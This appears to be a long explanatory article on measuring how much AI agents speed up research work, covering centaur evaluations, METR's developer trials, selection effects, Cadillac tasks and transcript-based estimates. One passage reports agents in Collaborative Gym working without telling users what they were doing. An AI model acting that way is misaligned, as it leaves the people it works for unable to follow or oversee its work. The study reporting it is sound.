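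Users sometimes helped a model reach the right answer and sometimes led it to a wrong one. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model almost always got wrong alone but a user answered correctly with its help. In nearly half of these conversations the model itself gave the right answer, apparently helped by the user's wording, though some of these successes were probably luck because each question offered only a few options. In the opposite case, GPT-4o always got a question right alone but the user still ended up with a wrong answer. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it often failed because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary detail. A model that asked for the missing detail might have prevented many of these errors without improving its benchmark score.

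### How often do scientists follow up?

Working scientists often ask AI to clarify, check or revise its output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free plan from OpenAI. On average, the scientists followed up in this way on about a third of their requests. Within the same type of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

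A follow-up is a sign of assistance, but the lack of one doesn't necessarily mean the scientist delegated the task. They may have accepted the answer, corrected it by hand or given up. These rates are also separate from the intervention rates OpenAI has measured among its own staff.

The scientists also often used ChatGPT for the kind of criticism that solo tests don't score. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, they asked it to refine an existing idea in about 36% of messages about ideas and to propose a research question in about 23%. In another 35%, they wanted help with a specific question they already had. We would learn little about the first two uses from a benchmark that gives an agent a question and marks the finished project.

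OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. They estimated that AI made them almost twice as fast at research tasks, but about 45% said that the time spent checking or correcting its answers limited its value, as 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. The participants had signed up to use AI and were judging their own productivity, so their estimate of the speedup could easily be too high. Software sorted the messages without anyone at OpenAI reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could check the categories by hand.

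*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), Google's survey of more than 600 scientists, reports how much time AI saves over a whole week instead of on single tasks. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours, which for a 40-hour week is an uplift of about 40/33 ≈ 1.2. The two surveys would agree if AI roughly doubled the speed of about a third of a scientist's work, though they asked different people and both rely on self-reports. *AI in Science* also found substantial demand for ways to verify AI output, so output that is easier to check would probably save these scientists more time.

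### Scoring the team

One way to include these abilities is to score a person and an AI together. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls this a "centaur evaluation", after the chess term for a human–computer team. The designer specifies who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score their joint result.

Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes the performance of a team using model *i* as

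$$Y = f_i(K, L),$$

where *K* is the budget for running the model and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. The autonomous score is *f*(*K*, 0), and *f*(0, *L*) is what the person achieves alone. The project also wants tests to report how much each extra minute of human time adds. In the invented example at the start of this section, the agent succeeds 10% of the time alone, and a half-hour hint after each failure raises that to 77.5%. An agent that succeeded 40% of the time alone but recovered from only a quarter of its failures would reach 55%. It would rank first in a solo test and second in a team test.

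The same function also gives a task speedup, which is the time a person needs to reach a given level of performance alone divided by the time they need to reach it with the model. This ratio can't be calculated from a single autonomous score, because that score measures performance only when the person spends no time on the task.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson also argue that tests influence what developers build. If a leaderboard ranks models by how well they work without people, developers have a reason to replace people instead of helping them. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument, but they would keep solo tests for quick screening and for systems that must work alone. They also note that tests for dangerous uses, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, in effect already measure what a person and a model can do together. Testing the model alone would greatly underestimate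 that danger, for much the same reason that it can underestimate help with research.

In Collaborative Gym, 99 people worked with an agent running GPT-4o in 150 sessions, split equally between planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper and analysing a table of data. They preferred the joint result to what a fully autonomous agent produced from the same request in 86% of trips, 66% of related-work sections and 74% of analyses. Shao and colleagues also recorded communication failures in 65% of sessions, such as agents working without telling the user what they were doing.

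The preference for joint results probably overstates their quality somewhat. People may like a result better because they helped to make it, and an autonomous agent can't find out which cities a traveller wants to visit. The comparison also leaves out the human time spent on the joint result. A researcher might reasonably choose a slightly worse analysis that needed no attention over a better one that needed an hour. The GPT-4o results don't show whether people still improve on what today's much stronger agents do alone.

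### The costs of testing with people

Tests like these are rare mainly because they are expensive, and differences between people add to the expense. In RealHumanEval, tasks took 358 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If that is the typical spread between people, a study would need roughly 400 programmers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.3% speedup at the usual significance level. RealHumanEval had about 25 to 35 per group. Having the same people try both models would reduce the number needed, but each person would then need different tasks for the two models.

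Asking users which model they prefer is easier, but their answers may not show which one helps them more. Programmers in RealHumanEval accepted 15% of the code suggestions from GPT-3.5 and 5% of those from CodeLlama-34b, yet the two models saved them similar amounts of time.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that testers could share platforms and recruit crowd workers. This would work for questions like those in ChatBench, but crowd workers can't replace a researcher who has spent years with a codebase. Results also depend on how experienced people are with the tool and how the tool lets them work. When Shao and colleagues compared their original version with one that made people and agents take turns, users preferred the original 70% of the time, even though the agent was identical. A team score is therefore harder to compare across laboratories or years than the score of an agent working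 alone.

Testers could save money by replacing the person with a language model. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) does this with ASI-Bench's projects. A simulated researcher has the advice on method. The agent can consult this researcher, must submit its plan for approval, and presents its results for review. This tests several of the missing abilities, provided the simulated researcher behaves enough like a real one.

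The evidence on whether simulated users can stand in for real ones is mixed. In Collaborative Gym, sessions with real and simulated users had similar patterns of errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the agent later tested with real users finished only 74% of trip plans within the step limit when it worked with simulated ones, whereas real users made sure that every session produced a result. In ChatBench, by contrast, simulated users made too few human mistakes, so they greatly overestimated how accurate people would be. Before any special training, they also predicted which questions real users would get right less well (correlations of 0.41 and 0.39 for the two models) than a test of the model alone did (0.49 and 0.61).

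Chang and colleagues raised those correlations to 0.63 and 0.65 by training the simulator on real conversations from their experiment. Doing the same for AI research would first require recording many researchers working with agents on real projects, which is the expensive step that simulated users are meant to avoid.

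## How does choosing which tasks go to the AI distort the measurements?

Researchers give agents the tasks they expect AI to do well and keep the rest, so recordings of their work with agents would include only those tasks. This makes an agent more useful than its score suggests, because the score covers every task on a fixed list, including tasks nobody would give to an agent. Choosing tasks this way also causes *selection effects*, biases that arise when the tasks or people in a study are not a random sample.

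Choosing tasks well can make a large difference to the speedup. In the earlier example of a four-hour task, the agent succeeded half the time, and writing the request and doing a long review took a total of 2.25 hours. Handing over every task was slower than working by hand, with a speedup of 0.94. But suppose the agent always succeeds on half of these tasks and always fails on the other half, and the researcher can tell which are which. If the researcher hands over only the tasks the agent can do, the average time falls to (2.25 + 4) / 2 ≈ 3.1 hours, a speedup of 1.28, even though the agent's score is still 50%.

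People can't sort tasks perfectly. If the agent succeeded on 75% of the tasks the researcher handed over, and would have succeeded on 25% of the others, the speedup would be only 1.10. So uplift depends partly on how well people can predict what an agent will get right, which a test of the agent alone doesn't measure.

### A hundred hours of work

Suppose a researcher has 100 hours of work. For 60 of those hours, mostly planning experiments and debugging large training runs, AI makes the work 1.2 times as fast. The other 40 hours go to scripts for processing data, which AI makes ten times as fast. The true speedup is

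$$\frac{100}{60/1.2 + 40/10} = \frac{100}{54} \approx 1.85.$$

Now suppose the researcher joins a trial that randomly forbids AI on some tasks. If the researcher keeps all of the scripts out of the trial to avoid having to write any by hand, the trial would find a speedup of 1.2. A study that looked only at records from a coding agent, which the researcher uses just for the scripts, would find a speedup of 10. Both studies could measure their own tasks perfectly and still be far from 1.85.

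Withholding only some of the scripts also changes the measured speedup. If half stay out, the trial covers 80 hours of work, which AI reduces to 52, a speedup of 1.54.

A complete list of tasks isn't enough either, because the speedups also have to be combined correctly. Averaging them weighted by the original hours gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 10 ≈ 4.7, which is much too high because it ignores Amdahl's law.

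### METR's late-2025 trial

Withholding badly affected a real trial in late 2025. That August, METR began a larger version of its earlier experiment, which had found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task after a developer had submitted it.

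| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| New | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals include no change, so neither result alone shows that AI helped. The estimate for the new developers is smaller, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The smaller estimate is still a little surprising, because METR recruited these developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones where knowledge of old code should matter less.

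METR thinks the developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year before, partly based on conversations with them. But it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. One of the original developers was torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. Another developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

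Developers who did take part often withheld tasks. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Such a task has a speedup of 10, the same as the scripts in the invented example.

The trial also paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first one, which probably made them less willing to put up with a day of slow work. METR suspects that the lower pay contributed to the selection but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. METR can't separate the two effects, because pay fell while the tools were improving.

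Random assignment doesn't solve these problems, because it happens after people have decided what to submit. The comparison between working with and without AI is still fair for the submitted tasks, but those tasks differ from the ones developers normally do.

Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one completed none of them. Suppose each group has four short tasks and one long one. Without AI, the short tasks take two hours each and the long one takes 12, for an average of four hours. With AI, the short tasks take 1.5 hours each and the long one takes three, for an average of 1.8, so AI makes the work 2.2 times as fast. If people give up on the long task when they can't use AI, the average without AI drops to two hours, and AI appears to make the work only 1.1 times as fast.

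Analysts can partly correct for this by adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take. This helps with abandoned tasks that looked long from the start, but not with tasks that developers abandoned because they were harder than expected.

Some developers also had trouble recording their time, and they often switched to something unrelated while an agent was working. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, but with an agent it takes ten minutes of attention and 40 minutes of waiting. A developer who records all 50 minutes shows a speedup of 1.2, while one who records only the ten shows a speedup of 6. The second figure is the task speedup as defined earlier, provided the developer does something useful during the wait. With several agents running at once, it's even harder to say which task each minute belongs to.

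Finally, developers told METR that code quality and the amount of testing or documentation sometimes differed depending on whether they had used AI. The trial records no gain if someone uses AI to write twice as many tests in the same time, and it overstates the gain if the code is worse and somebody has to fix it later.

### How much could the missing tasks change the result?

An outside reanalysis of METR's public data suggests that AI's effect varied between tasks. Overall, tasks took 6% less time with AI. Developers had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before METR randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI. Where they expected AI to save at least an hour, tasks took 12% less time, compared with 5% for the rest.

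This makes METR's explanation more believable, because withholding tasks biases the result downwards only if developers can tell, at least roughly, which tasks AI would speed up most. But the evidence is fairly weak. The reanalysis gives no measure of uncertainty for its estimates, and the one-hour cutoff was chosen to make the difference look large, so other cutoffs would probably show a smaller one.

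The effect also seems to vary between developers. A model that allowed for this variation gave an average reduction in task time of 7%, and 25% for the developer whom AI seemed to help most. The reanalysis then includes a rough correction for selection, which assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing from the data and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest gains. The corrected estimate is a reduction of about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25 times.

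The correction deliberately leans towards a large effect, but the true effect could be larger still, because the correction can only extrapolate from tasks that developers submitted. In the 100-hour example, a trial that contained only planning and debugging would provide no evidence that AI makes work on the scripts ten times as fast, however carefully someone analysed the variation within it.

Suppose AI reduces the time for submitted tasks by 6%, but a quarter of the work is missing and AI does that part ten times as fast. The overall speedup would then be

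$$\frac{1}{0.75 \times 0.94 + 0.25/10} \approx 1.37.$$

If half of the work is missing, the speedup is 1.92. METR says selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. That makes the second case less likely for the average developer, but it could still describe the heaviest users of AI, whose work is probably the most similar to research inside an AI company.

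### Studies that see only work done with AI

Records of people using agents have the opposite problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found time savings factors of 1.5 to 13, but its records left out everything staff did without Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent, at a time savings factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, which go no faster. The factor for the whole day is (4 × 4 + 4) / 8 = 2.5.

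The "time without AI" in such a study is also a guess. METR's language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would take, but people tend to work on tasks they specialise in, so they would often be faster. Staff who estimated the savings for their own tasks gave lower figures than the model. The model also tended to count a task as successful if the user closed the session without complaining.

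The staff member with the highest savings ran at least 2.3 agents at once on average, while the others averaged between about 1.05 and 1.5. METR's trials had developers complete tasks one at a time, so they may miss a real benefit of running several agents at once. But someone with several agents to keep busy may start giving them less important work.

Researchers who choose a study's tasks themselves can avoid some of these biases, but they may introduce another. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that a good study task is important, fairly hard and easy to grade, and that AI companies have strong reasons to train their next models on such tasks. A new model's speedup would then be higher on the chosen tasks than on engineers' work as a whole.

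### Cadillac tasks

Researchers do some tasks only because they take little effort with AI, like the low-value jobs at METR that Kwa described. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". One example is a polished interactive dashboard for a dataset that a researcher would otherwise have looked at in a simple plot.

To separate the time such tasks save from what they are worth, METR (2026) defines three versions of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they would have chosen without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they now choose would take without AI. Uplift in value compares what the work is worth. Under some simplifying assumptions,

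$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}.$$

Uplift measured on the tasks researchers did before AI is too low, because it leaves out what they gain by moving their time to work that AI speeds up. If it is measured on the tasks they choose once they have AI, it is too high, because the comparison assumes they would otherwise do all of that work by hand. Economists have known since the 1920s that price indices have the same problem, which arises because shoppers buy more of whatever becomes cheaper.

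One of METR's examples, scaled up here to a 40-hour week, shows how much the three can differ. Before AI, a document takes an engineer one hour and a pull request (a proposed change to the code) takes five. The engineer writes 20 documents and four pull requests a week. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour, and the engineer now produces 20 of each a week.

- The old work would now take 24 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.67.
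- The new work would have taken 120 hours without AI instead of 40, an uplift of 3.
- If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from about 8.9 to 20, an uplift of 2.24.

A survey of this engineer's time savings could show a threefold speedup even though the work is worth only 2.24 times as much. METR found a gap of about this size in its survey of 349 technical workers. The median gain in speed was a factor of 3, compared with the 1.4 to 2 for value mentioned earlier. METR had predicted this gap because people use AI for extra, lower-value tasks. But only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

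Cadillac tasks are the extreme case. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that time savings can overstate their value by any amount. Let *t*₀ and *t*₁ be the hours one job takes before and after AI, and *x*₀ and *x*₁ the number of jobs people choose to do. If we measure value in hours of the person's time, the gain from AI lies between two limits:

$$(t_0 - t_1)\,x_0 \;\le\; \text{gain in value} \;\le\; (t_0 - t_1)\,x_1.$$

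Suppose a dashboard used to take 40 hours and takes one with AI, and a researcher who never made any now makes five. We can infer that each dashboard is worth at least one hour of the researcher's time, because the researcher spends that much on it, and at most 40, because otherwise the researcher would have made one before. The net gain from all five, after subtracting the hour spent on each, is between zero and 39 × 5 = 195 hours. Counting the time saved as the gain assumes the top of that range.

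Older AI tools can narrow the range. If last year's model had already cut the time to ten hours and the researcher still made no dashboards, each one is worth at most ten hours, and the gain from all five is at most 45 hours. Similarly, one of the two economists began making apps for personal use only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in one attempt, because even with earlier coding tools they weren't worth the effort. Months of work now take minutes, but Cunningham and Whitfill call the change in value modest.

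A new task isn't necessarily unimportant, though. A dashboard worth 35 hours of work would also have taken too long to justify before AI, but it would be well worth building in one hour. Some new tasks may have been impossible for anyone on the team, however much time they had. If someone didn't do a task before AI, that shows only that it would have taken more time than it was worth, or that they couldn't do it.

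Much of the work in METR's records seems to be work that people would not have done without AI. For one staff member, this was true of the equivalent of 3.5 of the eight pull requests that METR checked, which made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If those changes were worth nothing, a measured saving of 10x would correspond to only 5.3x for that person, because the time spent making them still counts. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't otherwise have happened. Both numbers depend on people guessing what they would have done without AI.

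Even a study based on old tasks can overestimate uplift if it sorts work into broad categories. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude in categories covering about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for the observed tasks by 80%. The 17% figure depends on everything in those categories going five times as fast. But in a category such as "prepare reports and memos", people may give Claude the memos that only summarise a document and write the difficult ones themselves. If only a fifth of the work in each category went five times as fast, the same calculation would give about 3.5%.

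METR's ordering of the three uplifts also depends on people knowing where AI helps and dividing their time accordingly. The developers in the early-2025 trial evidently didn't know where it helped. If people give AI many tasks that it slows down, uplift on new tasks could even be lower than uplift on old ones.

The same selection can push two studies in opposite directions. These are the likely effects on the estimated speedup in METR's late-2025 trial and in a study of agent records:

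| Selection | METR's trial | Agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Too low, because the keenest users of AI stay away | Too high, if heavy users supply most of the records |
| Which tasks people submit | Too low, because they keep back tasks that AI would speed up a lot | Too high, because the records omit work done without AI |
| Which tasks people finish | Too low, if long tasks without AI drop out | Too high, if abandoned attempts count as successes |
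| Which tasks exist only because AI is cheap | Too high as a measure of value | Too high as a measure of value |

Developers told METR that agents had changed the types of task they attempted, so this kind of selection affects METR's trial to some extent. METR thinks the tasks in its trials plausibly lie between what people did before AI and what they do now. It still considers the late-2025 result a probable lower bound, so it must think the tasks missing from the trial affect the result more than the change in task types does.

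That seems right for time saved, but it is less clear for value. The developer who avoided submitting tasks that take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it might never have done some of them by hand. Including these Cadillac tasks would raise the measured speedup much more than the value of the developer's work.

### Why success rates on delegated work are hard to compare

AI companies also track how often agents succeed at the tasks their staff hand over. These rates have an advantage over test scores because they come from real work, but they change whenever staff hand over different kinds of tasks.

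Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks people give it are easy. Its overall success rate is 80%. A better model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 55% of hard ones. People trust it more, so 70% of the tasks they give it are hard, and the overall rate falls to 67% even though the model is better at both kinds of task. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the model. If people first give the original agent equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it succeeds 65% of the time. Once they learn to do most of the hard ones themselves, so that 80% of the tasks they give it are easy, it succeeds 80% of the time.

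The mix of tasks people give to AI changes in practice. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, as people moved to handing over more complete jobs such as deploying software and analysing data. Some tasks almost disappear. Engineers used to spend a lot of time building basic parts of web pages by hand, but moved on to other work after Claude Sonnet 3.5 largely automated this.

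Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations, and that the tasks they chose didn't explain the difference. They may have learned to use it better, or early adopters may be unusually skilled. In either case, many new users joining could lower the average success rate without any change in the model.

A similar effect may have influenced how long Claude Code works before it stops. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the 99.9th percentile of this time rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat from the middle of the month. Anthropic suggests two possible explanations, neither of which would mean that the agent had become less capable: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned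 from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

Comparing tasks of similar difficulty helps reduce this distortion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded without correction on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose within several difficulty groups, after excluding tasks whose outcome was uncertain. But people can still choose which open-ended tasks to delegate, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

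Those choices probably can't explain a rise of 50 points. Suppose Claude succeeds on 90% of the easier tasks in the group and 10% of the harder ones. If the model hadn't improved, the share of easier tasks would have to grow from 20% to about 83% to raise the overall success rate from 26% to 76%. Such a large shift within six months seems unlikely, so most of the rise is probably real. A rise of five or ten points would be much harder to interpret.

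Even an accurate success rate on delegated tasks doesn't measure how well AI would do on the tasks people keep, or what share of the work it does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its delegated tasks could be doing a tenth of a team's work or nearly all of it.

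## How can uplift be measured when few researchers will work without AI?

Researchers can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best if the testers choose the task, and fewer people will refuse to take part if everyone gets a good model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that does both. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant then had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a task much like the slow training script in the earlier example.

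People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8. Because the baseline is an older model, this is the speedup on the task from switching to a newer one. The result is early and comes from a single task, and METR reviews notes like this one less thoroughly than its main research.

### What the new design fixes

METR's late-2025 trial forbade AI on half of each developer's tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, distrust its result mainly because many developers refused to work that way, which the pilot doesn't ask anyone to do. Counting only active human time also makes it easier to measure the time of people who do something else while their agents run, but the testers then need a rule about how long agents may run. Otherwise a participant could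 leave an agent running overnight and get a better script with no extra human time.

Large speedups also take fewer people to detect. A study would need roughly 400 programmers per model to detect the 8.3% speedup in RealHumanEval. If people differ as much on the fine-tuning script as they did on RealHumanEval's short tasks, about eight per model could detect a 1.8x speedup. If the spread is twice as large, which seems quite possible over eight hours of research, the study would need about 30 per model. Sixteen people working eight hours each would cost about $19,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial.

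### What a speedup of 1.8 leaves open

A large saving in time can come from a small difference in quality. Suppose the improvement in the script after *t* hours is proportional to *t* to the power *a*, and a better model multiplies that improvement by *k* at every point. The time speedup is then

$$\frac{t_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}}} = k^{1/a}.$$

With *a* = 0.5, a speedup of 1.8 means that people with the new model have improved the script 34% more by any given hour. With *a* = 0.2, where most of the progress comes early, it means only 12% more. So the result depends on the time budget. If people with the older model have almost stopped making progress by the eighth hour, a slightly better model can appear to save half a day, but a researcher who would have stopped after four hours anyway doesn't save that time.

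The pilot's comparison also can't measure uplift over working without AI. A group without AI might be easier to recruit for a fixed task than it was for the late-2025 trial, because going without AI for a paid day on someone else's script doesn't slow participants' own work. But after a year of using agents, some of them may be out of practice at writing code by hand. The measured speedup would then be larger than the speedup AI gives someone still in practice.

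Alternatively, testers could multiply the results of several comparisons. If people are twice as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, they would be 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 times as fast with Fable 5. Each comparison adds error, and three results that were each 30% too high would give a total 2.2 times the true value. Multiplying the results is also inexact because each comparison measures times at a different level of performance.

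Nor does the 1.8 apply to all the work researchers choose for themselves. A program can measure how fast a script runs, and models tend to be strongest on work of that kind. If a researcher spends a quarter of the week on such jobs and gains nothing on the rest, upgrading from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 gives a researcher uplift of only

$$\frac{1}{0.75 + 0.25/1.8} \approx 1.13.$$

A different script or group of people might also give a very different number. METR's early-2025 trial found that developers took 19% longer with AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much that result could vary if others repeated the trial. If AI's effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medical and economic experiments, a repeat could find anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. That range depends heavily on the comparison with medicine and economics, but it is a good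 reason to repeat the pilot on several tasks before relying on the 1.8.

### Guessing how long the work would take without AI

Testers can use a fixed set of tasks and estimate how long each would take without AI, so they don't need a group that works without it. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes tasks with estimated completion times for an engineer in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Each time a new model comes out, engineers would do the tasks with it, and the testers would compare their times with the estimates. An engineer who finished the interpreter in two hours would show a 40-fold speedup.

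The proposal puts the cost at about $10,000 per model for 50 tasks that take an average of an hour with AI. Tests with experts in a field such as AI research might cost ten times as much. Each task might also need two or three engineers, because one unusually fast person could distort the result.

The speedup of 40 is only as accurate as the guess of 80 hours, but comparisons between models don't depend on that guess. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, every model's speedup is twice what it should be, but the ratio between any two models' speedups is still correct. So this design, like METR's pilot, can show how much more a new model helps on the tasks than an old one, but not how much either helps in total.

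### Asking people what they gain

A survey can cover all of someone's work. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median gain in value was the 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier, but most respondents had jobs quite different from a researcher's job at an AI company. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, and only 71 respondents were classed as researchers.

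Value is closer to what we want to know than speed is, but it is harder to judge. An engineer may remember how long a pull request took before AI. But to estimate how much more valuable a week's work has become, they also have to imagine which tasks they would have done without AI and compare the value of the two sets.

The survey answers are hard to correct because even estimates of speed can be badly wrong. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but their time had increased by 19%, so they overestimated the speedup by a factor of 1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated their gain in value by the same factor, the real gain would be between 0.9 and 1.3 times. This correction may be far too harsh, because the developers in the trial used much weaker models and a threefold speedup is probably easier to notice than a small slowdown.

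Repeating a survey can show how uplift changes if the bias stays the same. If people always overestimate by half, they would report 1.5 when the true gain is 1 and 3 when it is 2, so the reported doubling would be correct. The bias could easily change, though, as people come to expect more from AI. Coarse answer options, which METR criticised in Anthropic's staff survey, would also hide smaller changes.

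A trial could partly check researchers' estimates of uplift. Before a trial like METR's pilot, researchers who had used both models could predict how much faster people would finish with Fable 5. If they predicted a speedup of 3x and the trial found 1.8x, we would have some idea of how much to discount their estimates for similar work. We would still know little about the accuracy of their estimates for choosing experiments or interpreting results.

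### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Companies already have records of what their staff do with agents, so studying them doesn't require anyone to change how they work. Amy Deng developed the method behind METR's time savings factors as a cheaper alternative to experiments. It takes a language model's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI and divides it by the time the person spent.

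Before the model makes its estimate, analysts have to remove duplicate files and avoid counting an agent's subagents (other agents it starts to do parts of the job) as separate pieces of work. They also have to divide the person's time between overlapping sessions. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and the analyst assigns the full hour to each, the total is three hours of human time instead of one, and the savings factor is a third of what it should be.

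Deng calls the resulting factors a "soft upper bound" on uplift and thinks the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The bound is soft in part because a language model estimated how long the work would take by hand. If those estimates were too low, the true uplift could be higher than the bound.

Epoch AI used a similar method to estimate the engineering effort behind software written with AI. Because individual estimates were noisy, it took the median of several models' estimates and sorted the results into broad groups. Epoch describes its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build something different.

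Epoch's confidence intervals treat each day of each contributor's work as an independent observation. This could make them too narrow, because someone who gets a lot done on Monday probably does on Tuesday as well. Suppose a study has ten contributors with 50 days each, and the correlation between any two days of the same person's work is 0.3. The 500 days then contain about as much information as 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 32 independent days, and the intervals should be about four times as wide.

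Transcripts also don't usually show what happens to the work afterwards. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests by recent agents that passed a coding benchmark's automatic tests. If a model counts the hours a person would have needed to write an acceptable pull request as time saved by one that would be rejected, it overestimates the saving.

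The method is most useful for following changes within one company. Analysts can run the same model on transcripts from January and June, and a constant error in its estimates would cancel out. They can also rerun the old transcripts through a better model later, whereas they can't repeat a survey from January. But the trend would still be wrong if people used AI for more low-value work in June.

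### What company records can add

Uplift is only one of the things a company might want to track. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for how much AI research AI is doing, how fast models are improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. The ones most relevant to uplift answer these questions:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
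| Can agents do research tasks, and do people still improve the result? | Agents' scores; experiments comparing people alone, agents alone and teams |
| How much do staff think AI helps them? | Regular surveys, divided by team and type of work |
| How do researchers spend their time? | Hours spent on each activity, from time-tracking software |
| Is AI replacing some human work? | Number of researchers; share of compute used to run AI internally; compute as a share of research spending |
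| Are models improving faster? | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance |
| Are people checking AI's work well enough? | Time spent on oversight; defects in AI's work, by level of review |

Chan and colleagues' experiments with three groups would show whether a person still adds anything, which METR's 1.8 can't show by itself. If Fable 5 could have produced an equally fast script alone, the 4.4 hours of human work were unnecessary. What the result means also depends on the rules for how the teams work. If people mostly review the agent's work and the team does better, their review is probably useful. But if the person and the agent work on separate parts, the team may do better simply because more work gets done.

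These experiments are expensive, and people's skills vary, which makes results hard to compare from year to year. Companies may also be reluctant to publish the results. Chan and colleagues point out that a large advantage for human-AI teams could undermine a company's marketing of its agents, while an advantage for agents alone could make the public worry about jobs.

Spending records are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $600 million a year on compute for research and $400 million on staff, so compute makes up 60% of the total. If it spends another $800 million on chips for a bigger training run, the share rises to 78%, even if nobody uses AI at work. Tracking the share of compute that goes to running AI internally would help to distinguish greater AI use from larger training runs, but it would still not measure how much researchers gain from using AI.

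Headcount has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that fewer researchers could be a sign of automation, but a company that gets more out of each researcher may hire more. They also suggest watching whether the gap between the best and the average researcher grows, using salaries or compute budgets as a rough measure of performance. But top salaries could also rise because companies are competing for the same few people.

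Time tracking could help estimate *σ*, one of the unknowns in Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. In that model, researchers now spend about 17% of their time coding if *σ* is 0.5 and 83% if it is 2, so a few weeks of records could distinguish these cases. *β*, the share of time that went to coding before AI, affects the result much more, but tracking software installed now can't measure it. Companies that haven't yet changed how they work should therefore start tracking time before they do.

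The records need to show what people do with their time, because total hours may not change. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed put most of the time they saved into more research, and they reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If researchers at an AI company spend their extra time thinking of experiments that then wait for chips, their time savings could be real while progress hardly speeds up.

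Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute use from public information, but most of the other records are confidential. METR had unusually good access at Anthropic and still couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these metrics privately and perhaps publish totals for the industry. With so few leading companies, such totals could hide the most important differences. For example, an average pace of 1.5 times the earlier one could mean that one company had doubled its pace while another's had not changed.

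### How the designs compare

| Design | What stays fixed | Likely bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do their own tasks with and without AI | Random assignment within each person's submitted tasks | Too low, if keen users stay away or keep back suitable tasks | High; METR's late-2025 trial covered more than 800 tasks |
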